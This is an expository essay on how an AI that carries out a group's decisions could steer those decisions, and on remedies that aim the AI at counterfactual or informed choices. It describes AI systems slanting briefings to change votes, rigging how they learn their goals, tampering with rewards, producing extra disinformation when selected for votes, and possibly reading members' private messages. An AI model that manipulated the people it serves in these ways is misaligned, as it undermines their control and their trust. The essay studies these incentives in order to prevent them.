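# Aiming AI at what a group would have decided without the AI's influence

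## Why an AI that serves a group's decisions may steer them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could help carry out what an electorate or a parliament votes for. Some proposals for how societies should control AI would have such systems take their goals from a vote of the people they affect, rather than from the company that built them. But an AI that acts on whatever a group decides may also be able to change what the group decides, and it will usually do better under some decisions than under others. One family of proposed remedies aims the AI at a hypothetical decision that it cannot influence, such as the one the group would have made without it. People disagree about whether that works, and about whether anyone has a duty to obey a decision nobody made.

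A *policy* is a rule that determines what the AI does in every situation. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes, and the AI acts to get a high score.

### Votes as scores and votes as instructions

The simplest way to base an AI's goal on a vote is to reward the AI for winning votes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues did this with an investment game. People in groups of four could keep their coins or pay them into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then determined how the fund was shared. The researchers trained an AI to design that rule, rewarding it for votes from simulated players, which were neural networks that imitated how people had played and voted. Real players then compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. It won every comparison, with 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares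 and 54.5 per cent against a rule that paid people according to the fraction of their coins they had put in. But this AI could only set payouts, so it could win more votes only by designing a rule that people liked better once they had played under it.

Counting votes looks like a worse measure of success when an AI can influence voters through what it writes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write campaign statements, rewarding the statements that a panel of simulated voters preferred. The trained models won roughly 52 to 55 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. The share of statements that a checking model flagged as disinformation rose from 5.7 to about 7 per cent in one model and from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent in the other. Populist rhetoric also increased, and both changes occurred even though the models were instructed to stay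 truthful. Because the voters were simulated and the effects were modest, this is weak evidence about real elections. It is better evidence that selecting for votes can produce falsehoods nobody asked for.

A group's vote can also act as an instruction to the AI, by settling which reward function it pursues. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list the choice of reward function among the points in an AI's development where the people it affects could decide collectively. They note that a small number of decision-makers currently settle most such questions. When a vote sets the instruction, the AI is scored on doing what the vote selected, not on the votes themselves. It can still gain by changing the vote if it can score more under one instruction than under another and can affect which one it receives.

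Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the general form of this incentive. They treat a person's preferences as a reward function that changes over time, partly because of what the AI does. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores the exposure at −100, but once converted he scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob would give at each step, and there are more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him immediately, and he ends up satisfied. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems which maximise engagement over time come close to this set-up. The same arithmetic would apply if a legislature took Bob's place.

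This risk depends on how well AI can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in text conversations about UK policy. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the type of persuader. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. This is a concern for any group that takes its briefings from an AI, since a briefing is meant to supply a lot of information quickly. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes research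 with a similar pattern, in which the chatbots that gave the most information were the most persuasive and also gave the most misinformation.

Legislatures already use these tools. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, showing that 88 per cent of parliaments report using AI. In the persuasion experiments, though, the AI was told to persuade. The experiments show that AI can persuade people, but not how often it would do so without being told to.

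An AI can also influence a group without appearing to advocate anything. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that helps small groups find common ground. It drafts a set of candidate statements (for example, 32), predicts how each member would rank them, runs a simulated election on those predictions and shows the group the winner. Groups were less divided after using it. Good mediation may do exactly that, but the designers had trained the system on participants' rankings and ratings, and the people whose approval it was built to win changed their views while using it.

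### Learning a goal by asking

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out which ways of learning a goal allow this kind of steering. They consider an AI that pursues its reward function while still learning it, and so could increase its reward by influencing what people tell it about the goal.

Their running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child chooses one parent to ask, and that parent's answer permanently becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child scores 10 with the banker goal and only 1 with the doctor goal. Which parent the child chooses depends on what the child believes beforehand about the parents' answers.

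Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother then leads to a score of 10 and asking the father to a score of 1, so the child asks the mother and has in effect picked the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a goal-learning process *riggable* when the AI can push its expected result in a direction it prefers, as here. Rigging can be worthwhile for the AI even when it loses points. If asking the mother loses one point whichever goal comes out of it, the child still asks her, because 9 beats 1, even though the lost point is a loss under both the banker's scoring and the doctor's.

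A riggable process can also reward an agent for learning nothing. In a small simulation, Armstrong and colleagues placed a learning agent in a grid with a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents who would both say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked, its reward function was an even mixture of the banker and doctor goals. It learned to go straight for the money without asking either parent, which earned it half of the banker reward. Its reward was slightly negative when measured by the doctor goal, which both parents would have given it.

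Now suppose the child has no idea what either parent will say. Each is equally likely to give either answer, and one parent's answer gives no hint of the other's. Asking the mother gives an even chance of each career, and so does asking the father. The child cannot push the expected result anywhere, which makes the process *unriggable*. Formally, take every history *h* of actions and observations that could occur, and let *e*(*h*) be the mixture of reward functions, weighted by probability, that the process yields after *h*. The process is unriggable if the average

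Σ *P*(*h* | π) · *e*(*h*)

comes out the same for every policy π, from the start and from any point partway through. In the example it is half the banker function plus half the doctor function, whomever the child asks.

But the choice of parent still matters when the parents disagree. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process makes banking the correct goal if the child asks the mother, and medicine if the child asks the father. So nothing about the family before the child asks determines which career is right.

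If the parents always agree, the child cannot change the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The child does not know whether this is a banker family or a doctor family, but asking either parent reveals which it is. Such a process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that its result depends only on facts outside the AI's control. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced, as the case of the independent parents shows.

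Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show why the difference matters. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own colour to win. Before the flip, the agent can throw a switch that swaps the goals but not the colours. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is one half whether or not it throws the switch, so the process is unriggable. But if it throws the switch, its goal will be for its opponent to win, which it can achieve by losing on purpose, and that is much easier than winning.

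Commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested, as a guess, that the two properties could be understood in terms of treatment effects. An uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect in any single case, while an unriggable one is like a treatment that has no effect on average, though it may have large individual effects that cancel out. The chess switch fits the second description well because it reverses the goal every time but doesn't change the average.

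An unriggable process can also become riggable when the AI gains information. If the child with the independent parents overhears both answers in advance and they differ, the child can again pick a goal by picking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected result, but the post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that only the uninfluenceable version stays stable when extra information arrives. An AI that works closely with a group will learn a lot about how its members are likely to vote.

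An uninfluenceable process stops an AI from influencing which goal it learns, but not from manipulating people to achieve that goal. For example, if both parents would tell a child to "make us smile", the child gains nothing by choosing which parent to ask, but might gain a lot by secretly drugging them.

### The assembly and its AI

Suppose an assembly of 100 members must choose between building a flood barrier and paying relocation grants to the households at risk. An AI briefs the members before the vote and then carries out the option they choose. The vote determines the AI's reward function. The AI scores 6 for delivering the barrier if the members chose it, 10 for delivering the grants if they chose those, and 0 for delivering the wrong option. The grants might score higher only because payments are easier to complete than construction, and the difference is not evidence of which option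 is better for the residents.

Once the vote is over, this AI is as obedient as anyone could ask, because defying the result earns it nothing. The incentive to steer comes earlier. If *p* is the probability that the assembly votes for grants, the AI's expected score is

10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 4*p*,

so every ten percentage points added to *p* are worth 0.4. Turning a certain vote for the barrier into a certain vote for grants is worth 4, and the AI would accept any cost below that to bring it about. (Unlike the simulated agent that avoided both parents, it would have no reason to dodge the vote altogether, even with an even mixture of the two goals beforehand. Half of 10 is less than 6.)

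The members might never notice the steering, because a briefing can open with either the barrier's cost overruns or the grants', and every sentence in it can be true. An AI could also steer the decision without arguing for anything. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, sorts the ways of manipulating a collective choice into changing who counts, changing the values that the process records for each person, and changing how it combines them. Baum mostly has human manipulators in mind, but an AI that drafts the agenda could affect who attends the meeting.

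An AI that knows one briefing would lead to the barrier and another to the grants is like the child in the parents example who knows that the parents disagree. The assembly's vote is riggable. It would be uninfluenceable only if the members would vote the same way whatever the AI did, and then the briefing would be almost useless for deciding how to vote.

As a quick fix, the designers could set both scores at 10, which removes the incentive in this toy case. In a real case, they would have to know beforehand how well the AI could do under each option, and a rise in the price of steel could make the scores unequal again. Another quick fix would be to forbid the AI to brief anyone, but the members may badly want its information. A member who learns from the AI that the barrier would fail within ten years has a good reason to change sides. Baum makes the related point that teaching ethics also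 changes people's values, and few would want to stop it. A better fix would leave the AI free to inform the assembly but remove what it gains from changing the vote.

Both remedies rely on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Each needs a *baseline*, the hypothetical situation in which the group's decision is read off, such as one where the AI was never switched on. The *no-AI target* is the goal of carrying out what the assembly would have decided without the AI's influence. Armstrong and colleagues use this construction to make any goal-learning process uninfluenceable. The *informed target* is the goal of carrying out what the assembly would decide with better information or after reflection. Deliberative polls try to find out roughly this by surveying a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and discussion.

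## The case for aiming at what the group would have decided without the AI

The assembly's AI gains from a slanted briefing because the vote it influences is also the vote that sets its goal. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the members choose the flood barrier after a neutral briefing, and only a 20 per cent chance after a slanted one. If the AI's goal is to carry out the actual vote, the neutral briefing gives it an expected score of

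0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8,

and the slanted briefing gives it

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2.

The goal could instead be whatever the members would have chosen with no AI involved. If there is a 70 per cent chance that they would have chosen the barrier, and the AI can find out their choice before starting work, its expected score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2, whichever briefing it gives. Slanting the briefing, which was worth 2.4 points under the earlier goal, no longer gains it anything. The AI would still score higher if the unaided members favoured grants, but its briefing can't affect what they would have chosen without it.

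The no-AI target is attractive because none of the AI's influence can affect the goal it is given, so nobody has to separate fair influence from unfair influence to set that goal. A rule against manipulation, by contrast, requires a definition of manipulation and someone who can recognise it even in a briefing where every sentence is true.

The protection also doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more persuasive. An AI that could talk the members into anything would score 10 under the actual-vote goal and still only 7.2 under the no-AI goal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this kind of design in general. They expect a sufficiently capable system to find ways around most defences, such as walling off or encrypting the process that scores it, so they look instead for designs in which the system has nothing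 to gain by tampering.

### From an envelope to a formula

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If someone tells an AI to pursue the goal that was in an envelope an hour ago, the AI can't change the goal. If the instruction refers to the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the AI can write the goal itself. The instruction could also refer to the goal that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still put its own note in the envelope, but it can't learn from that note what would otherwise have been inside.

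For an assembly, the equivalent of the hour-old envelope is last year's vote. It is as safe from the AI's influence as a hypothetical vote and much easier to look up, but it goes out of date. If the river floods in spring, last year's vote doesn't take the flood into account, as a vote by unaided members in June would.

The same trick works for any goal-learning process. In symbols, the repaired process is

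*P*(*R* | η_π, μ) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | π, μ) · *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ).

The symbols mean the following:

- *R* is a reward function, such as "deliver the barrier".
- μ is the environment. It gives the probability of each thing the AI might observe next, whatever the AI has done so far, so it covers how the members would vote after any briefing or none.
- π is a policy that the designers fix beforehand to define the baseline. For the no-AI target it is a policy of doing nothing. The AI does not actually have to follow it.
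- *h* is a complete history of what the AI does and observes, and Σₕ means adding up over all such histories.
- ρ is the original goal-learning process, the one that needs repair. Given a history, it assigns a probability to each reward function. For the assembly, ρ makes the winning option the goal.
- η_π is the repaired process, which assigns probabilities to reward functions given only the environment.

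To use the formula, we take one possible environment and suppose the AI follows π in it. Each history that could result has probability *P*(*h* | π, μ), and given that history, the original process would have led to the goal *R* with probability *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ). Multiplying these two probabilities for each history and adding up the results gives the probability that *R* would have become the goal. If the unaided members would certainly choose the barrier, then in every possible history the AI does nothing and the barrier wins, so the barrier goal gets probability 1. If their vote would end in a tie and the chair would break it by tossing a coin, the barrier and the grants each get probability one half.

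The AI's actual behaviour appears nowhere on the right-hand side. But the AI does not know which environment it is in, so it has to average over its beliefs:

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | η_π, μ) · *P*(μ | *h*),

where the sum now runs over environments and *h* is what the AI has really done and seen. Its actions can change the second factor, which is what it believes about the environment, but they cannot change the first. By talking to the members the AI can learn how they would have voted without it, but it cannot alter the answer.

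### Two agents in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tried the construction in their simulated grid with the two parents. From the starting square, the money is one step north, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. Collecting the money earns 10 under the banker goal, collecting the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor goal, and every step subtracts 0.1 under both.

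An ordinary agent in this grid takes its goal from whichever parent it asks first. The researchers compared it with a counterfactual agent whose baseline policy is to walk to the mother. That agent's goal is therefore whatever she would say if it went to her, whether or not it goes. Both agents learned by trial and error, and the researchers scored both by the mother's answer.

Suppose the agents know that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and scores 9.9. The ordinary agent also ends up with the money, but it visits the mother first and scores 9.5. It learns nothing from the visit but has to make it, because its goal becomes "banker" only once she has said so.

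When both parents would say "doctor" and the ordinary agent goes straight for the money, its expected score is 4.9 but its actual score is −0.1. With the same information, the counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

In another run, all four combinations of answers were equally likely. The ordinary agent asked the father, who is nearer, and expected to score 5.2. The counterfactual agent made the longer trip to the mother and averaged 5.0. Measured by the mother's answer, the ordinary agent actually averaged 2.45. It scored 9.7 or 0.7 when the parents agreed, but −0.3 when they disagreed, because it fetched the wrong object.

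That last comparison is weaker evidence than the other two, because it depends on treating the mother's word as correct. If the baseline policy had led to the father, the ordinary agent would have been asking the right parent. The other two comparisons hold whichever parent is treated as correct. The extra steps in the pointless visit lower the score equally under either goal, and in the case of the refusal to ask, both parents would have said "doctor". Where the parents always agreed, the two agents behaved alike and both scored 5.2, so the repair did no harm there.

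All this is a toy illustration. The agents started with correct beliefs about how the parents might answer, and what each parent would say was built into the grid, so nobody had to work out what a large group, such as a hundred politicians, would have done.

### A safe policy in place of an off switch

The baseline can include the AI. Everitt and colleagues propose that an AI pursue the reward function its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy that nobody has optimised for any goal.

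They illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. The agent can also step on squares that flip the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. By their analysis, the best policy for an ordinary agent is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. The safe policy in this example is to go to the user and stay there. A counterfactual agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that its reward function would have ended up rewarding diamonds under this policy, so it collects diamonds.

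For the assembly, a safe policy might be for the AI to read out the engineers' report and then say nothing more. The AI's goal would be what the members would have decided after hearing that report. This may differ from what they would have decided with no AI at all, so the goal depends on which baseline is chosen.

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams of cause and effect to work out which incentives remain. An AI has an incentive to bring something about only if it can cause it and doing so would raise its reward. If the actual vote sets the goal, the AI's briefing can affect the vote, which affects the goal and therefore the AI's score. The counterfactual design scores what the AI actually builds against the goal that it predicts the vote would have set under the safe policy, and the actual briefing can't affect that goal. The actual vote can still give the AI evidence about the hypothetical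 one. Under certain assumptions, the AI's only remaining incentive concerning the actual vote is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one.

An assembly might welcome that incentive up to a point. An AI that benefits from knowing what members think without its help has a reason to poll them before briefing them, or to leave some unbriefed. But Everitt and colleagues warn that an incentive to gather information can also be harmful, and give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

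They also compare this design with one that tries to learn what people really want by treating whatever they say as evidence of it. The designers of such a system have to specify how people's words relate to their wants, because the system never observes the wants and so cannot learn the relationship from data. The no-AI target needs only a prediction of how people would have voted. Pollsters already attempt similar forecasts, and an AI can observe votes. The prediction still depends on members deciding in a way that is stable enough to learn and that works the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds. If those conditions hold, not needing a theory of members' true interests is probably the best reason to prefer the no-AI target to a more ambitious one.

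The AI can also prepare for several possible goals while it is unsure which one it will have, for instance by surveying the riverbank before anyone has voted. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this might also make such systems more careful about side effects.

### A public vote has effects of its own

The finding that the actual vote matters to the AI only as evidence rests on three assumptions that Everitt and colleagues make: that the reward function people actually give the AI cannot itself affect the rest of the world, that it carries no information about how the world will behave, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world and not on which reward function the AI has been given. These assumptions may be reasonable when the reward function is a file on a nearby computer, but they fit an assembly badly because its vote is a public act that other people respond to.

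Suppose the unaided members would have chosen the barrier and the AI knows it. Its goal is then to deliver the barrier, which would give it a score of 6. Suppose also that landowners and contractors will stop cooperating with the barrier if the actual members vote for grants. The AI would then have only an even chance of finishing it, and its expected score would fall to 3. It can gain up to 3 points by persuading the members to vote for the barrier, more than the 2.4 points it could gain by slanting before.

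This AI cannot gain by changing its goal, but it can gain by getting the members to agree with the goal it already has. That would mean slanting the briefing, though this may be less worrying because it would push the members towards what they would have chosen anyway. If the barrier had become a bad idea, the AI would not warn them, because they might then stop cooperating.

To remove this incentive, the designers would have to make the AI's chances of success independent of how the members vote. That might be possible for a narrow technical task, but it looks very hard for a public project that needs money and permits.

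### Letting the group change its mind

A flood defence takes years, and the assembly's views would change over that time even without an AI. The construction with π and ρ gives the AI one reward function for the whole period. Carroll and colleagues describe an objective, which they call "natural shifts", that lets the goal change as people's views would have changed. It scores each step by the views they would have held at that step if the AI had done nothing. The AI looks for the policy that maximises

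E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

Here θ is a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and R_θ is the reward function of someone in that state. At step t, the AI takes action aₜ and the world moves from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁. The policy π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, so P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) is the probability that the person would have been in state of mind θ at step t if the AI had done nothing. The sums run over all steps and all states of mind, and E is the average over the ways things could go under the policy the AI actually follows. The formula therefore scores the results of the AI's actual policy with the reward functions the person could have had if the AI had done nothing, weighted by their probability.

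In the earlier example, Bob would not have become a conspiracy theorist on his own. Under natural shifts, every exposure therefore scores −100, however much the converted Bob likes it, so the best policy is to leave him alone.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial views would also protect him, but it would hold him to those views. If Bob already believed in conspiracies and later began to doubt them, an AI serving his initial views would pull him back. Scoring by natural shifts would allow any change that would have happened without the AI. An assembly needs the same freedom, because an election or a bad winter can change what its members want. Carroll and colleagues think their model could be adapted to a group by treating the group's aggregated preferences as the changing reward function, though they leave that to future work.

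The objective removes one reason to influence people, but others remain. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. Left to himself, he never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would dislike living as one.

Without the AI, Derek would have stayed ambitious and written no poetry, though he would have wanted to be a poet. The natural shifts objective scores every step by the wishes of this unaided Derek. The best policy is therefore to push Derek into poetry and keep him there, even though the poet he becomes would rate each further step at −10. The AI changes Derek's wishes as a side effect of giving the unaided Derek what he wanted, and gains nothing from the change itself.

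Something similar could happen to the assembly. Suppose that without the AI, its members would have wanted the barrier but could never have got it built. With the AI's help construction begins, and after two years of noise and rising bills the members want to stop. Without the AI, they would not have experienced any of this and would still want the barrier, so the AI keeps building.

Researchers disagree about how much side effects of this kind matter. Some have aimed to remove only the direct incentive to change people, assuming that accidental changes tend to be less harmful. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, use "path-specific objectives", which leave effects that run through people's preferences out of what the AI optimises. Carroll and colleagues count side effects as influence. They doubt that the assumption is safe, and point out that it fails in Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation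 of a recommender system. The case of Derek supports them, since it makes little difference to him whether anyone intended his unhappiness as a poet.

### When the AI cannot find out the answer

The score of 7.2 for either briefing assumed that the AI could discover what the unaided members would have chosen. Suppose instead that it can't, and that it has to start work believing there is a 60 per cent chance they would have chosen the barrier. Its expected scores are

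barrier: 0.6 × 6 = 3.6

grants: 0.4 × 10 = 4.0.

The AI pays out the grants, although it thinks the members would probably have chosen the barrier. It would build the barrier only if it were more than 62.5 per cent sure of that, because a success with grants counts for more than a success with the barrier. Nobody has rigged anything to cause this problem, and the AI's beliefs may be accurate.

The scores therefore need a common scale. If delivering the right option earned 10 in either case, the barrier would have an expected score of 6 and the grants 4, so the AI would build the barrier. But setting the scores equal is also a judgement, because wrongly leaving a town without a barrier may be much worse than wrongly leaving its residents without grants. An AI that ignored this difference would take the wrong risks. Once the AI knows how the hypothetical vote would have gone, the scale no longer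 affects which option it picks, so the problem is only as serious as the uncertainty about that vote.

The incentive to investigate can be strong. With the same numbers, learning the answer for certain would raise the AI's expected score from 4.0 to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6, so it would give up as much as 3.6 points to find out. That could be enough for it to run a careful opinion poll, or to read the members' private messages.

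The no-AI target also gives the AI no reason to brief the members well. In the opening example, the AI scores 7.2 whether it gives them a neutral briefing, a slanted one or a blank page. If a good briefing took any effort, the AI would do better to hand in the blank page. An assembly that wants good briefings would have to reward them separately, for instance by scoring the AI's factual claims against what later turns out to be true.

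### What the designers must settle in advance

Armstrong and colleagues concede that designers who want an uninfluenceable goal-learning process have to work out a great deal rigorously beforehand, because a process that people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. Even the child's simple rule of asking a parent needs exact definitions of "asking" and "parent". The assembly's designers would have to define what counts as the AI's influence, which members are voting and on what motion. They would also need a rule for members who lose their seats halfway through construction. If the designers get any of this wrong, the members cannot fix it by voting again, because the AI does not take its goal from actual votes.

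Everitt and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to build the AI to plan as if its current way of learning goals will stay in place, even though people may change it. Such an AI has no incentive to resist the change, because its plans take no account of it. If the hypothetical target began to cause trouble, people could replace it with one that follows their current instructions. But this also means that the protection lasts only as long as the people in charge of the system leave the target in place. Everitt and colleagues add that counterfactual designs can take a lot of computing power.

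Some researchers use a baseline to limit influence rather than to supply goals. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would let an AI shift people's preferences away from where they would have been under a baseline policy, but would cap the shift at each step and in total. For the assembly, such a limit might bar any briefing from moving the probability of a vote for grants by more than five percentage points. Every ten points are worth 0.4 to an AI that carries out the actual vote, so it could gain at most 0.2 by slanting the briefing. But the limit would also apply to honest briefings. If the AI discovered that the barrier would fail within ten years, it could not tell the members in any way that changed many minds.

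The no-AI target lets the AI tell the members everything, but the AI may then ignore what they decide after hearing it. Suppose they hear that the barrier will fail, believe it, check it with their own engineers and vote for grants. Without the AI they would never have known and would have chosen the barrier, so the AI builds the barrier. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy. Having the safe policy read out the engineers' report would help only if the report already contained the warning.

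Carroll and colleagues describe the same loss in the case of an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she does not want the trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Her case has the same mathematics and numbers as Bob's, so the objective that keeps Bob away from conspiracy theories also leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues' own alternative, "unambiguous desirability", leaves her there too, because it permits only policies that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction. Kanwal and Tran similarly consider baselines without intervention suitable for limiting manipulation but inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The no-AI target would also preserve an assembly's ignorance about its flood barrier, though that is a milder problem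 than addiction or discrimination.

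## The case for aiming at what the group would decide if well informed

With the no-AI target, the AI builds the flood barrier even after it discovers that the barrier will fail within ten years, because the unaided members would have chosen it. But they would have chosen it only because they believed it would keep their homes dry. With the informed target, the AI delivers what they would choose if they knew about the fault, which would probably be the grants.

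People usually vote to get something, and a false belief can lead them to vote in a way that defeats their purpose. An AI that carries out such a vote to the letter acts on the mistake instead of helping the voters get what they wanted. If the AI aims at what the group would have decided without its influence, it will repeat every mistake the members would have made on their own, including any it could have corrected with one sentence.

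The informed target also protects against slanted briefings, as long as the designers settle in advance which information counts, which is itself disputed. Suppose there is an even chance that well-informed members would choose the barrier, and the AI can find out their choice before starting work. Its expected score is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 whichever briefing it gives the actual members, so it gains nothing by slanting one. It does gain by investigating the barrier, because working out its goal requires facts such as whether the barrier would fail. Learning such facts can't change the AI's goal under the no-AI target. Under either target, the AI would have no reason to share them with the members.

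### Informed and mistaken preferences

The economist John Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes people's actual preferences from their *informed preferences*, the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. B would be quite ineffective and the best treatment is medicine A, so Ron's informed preference is for A. Harsanyi calls the preference for B *mistaken* and argues that ethics and welfare economics should go by informed preferences.

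Harsanyi's standard is what Ron himself would want if he knew the facts, not what a doctor would want in his place. Two people who know the same facts can still want different things. Most patients in severe pain would want strong painkillers, but Sigmund Freud refused them in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly. Harsanyi would accept either choice from a patient who had weighed the facts. In the same way, a member who knows that the barrier will last only ten years might still want it, perhaps to give the town time to move, and an AI aiming at the group's informed decision would count that as support for the barrier.

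In *The case for modelled democracy*, the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) makes the stronger claim that people's informed preferences are their real ones. His example is a voter who supports cutting immigration in the false belief that this will help the economy, and later learns the truth. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that the voter would feel worse about this past support than about a stranger's support for the same bad policy. He thinks this is because the voter acted against what they really preferred all along. If the voter's preference had simply changed, he argues, they would feel the same about both.

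This argument from regret isn't conclusive, since people also feel worse about their own mistakes because they are responsible for them. A driver who dents a neighbour's car feels worse than a passer-by who sees the dent, but that doesn't show what either of them preferred. Still, the case for the informed target requires only the weaker claim that people would rather have their aims served than their errors, and it is hard to imagine Ron disagreeing with that once he has recovered.

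Some definitions of "well informed" require more than the facts known at the time. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), the political scientist Scott Althaus cites Jane Mansbridge's view that people's interests lie in what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would know in retrospect if they could first live out the consequences of each choice. Mansbridge's standard would help the assembly that wanted the barrier until it had lived through two years of noise and rising bills. Unlike the no-AI target, it takes that experience into account before construction starts.

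### Informing a sample of people

Harsanyi acknowledges that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. One way to estimate them is to inform some people and then ask what they think. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll* for this purpose. Participants answer a survey before and after a balanced briefing and discussion. Their second answers indicate what the wider public might think if everyone had gone through the same process.

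A deliberative poll differs from Harsanyi's definition in two ways. It adds discussion, so participants hear from people whose lives differ from theirs, whereas Ron only needs a medical fact. It also gives participants information without ensuring that they absorb it. Ahlstrom-Vij reports Althaus's objection that being informed also involves habits of thought and background knowledge that take more than a couple of days to acquire.

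The same gap affects a baseline in which the AI reads out the engineers' report and then stops, because the members might not believe the report. *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023) makes the general point that what people would do if they knew something can differ from what they would do if someone told them, because they may refuse to believe it. A designer therefore has to choose between aiming for what the members would decide after hearing the facts and what they would decide if they knew them. The second target is closer to the argument about serving people's aims, but the first is much easier to test.

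### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious version of the informed target comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He proposes that the first superintelligent AI should begin by acting on the volition of humankind as a whole, worked out by imagining people improved in several ways. He defines this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", followed by further conditions. They work as follows:

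- **"Knew more."** Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- **"Thought faster."** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, this person would see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also includes thinking more intelligently.
- **"Were more the people we wished we were."** Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In truth Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The killing is not part of Fred's volition, since a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.
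- **"Had grown up farther together."** The AI should predict how people would influence one another, not what each would decide alone in a padded cell.
- **"Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges."** If humanity's future depends on decisions that nobody can yet predict, the AI should leave the options open.
- **"Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere."** The AI acts where people's volitions agree. This is not a majority vote, because strength and clarity count too. A weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.
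- **"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated."** People's own wishes determine which of their desires count. The AI would ask whether Fred wants a given desire included before asking what follows from it.
- **"Interpreted as we wish that interpreted."** The procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

Harsanyi's definition covers the first condition. It also covers part of the second, because it requires people to make full use of their information. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, sets a very high standard by imagining people who know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments, understand themselves perfectly and have better self-control.

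Yudkowsky gives two main reasons for going so far. One is fairness, since the programmers of such an AI are ordinary people who deserve no more say than anyone else. The other is that moral views have changed a great deal, as with slavery, which many societies once treated as normal. An AI built on a fixed list of principles would preserve its programmers' moral errors, much as the no-AI target preserves an assembly's factual errors. Yudkowsky also intends the procedure only as a starting point, which an extrapolated humanity could replace with something better.

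He recognises that the results become less trustworthy with *distance*, which is how far the imagined people are from the real ones. At a short distance, people would readily agree with the result if someone explained it to them. At a medium distance they would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. He also measures *spread*, which is how unpredictable someone's volition is, and *muddle*, which is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would want a banana only if they didn't get one.

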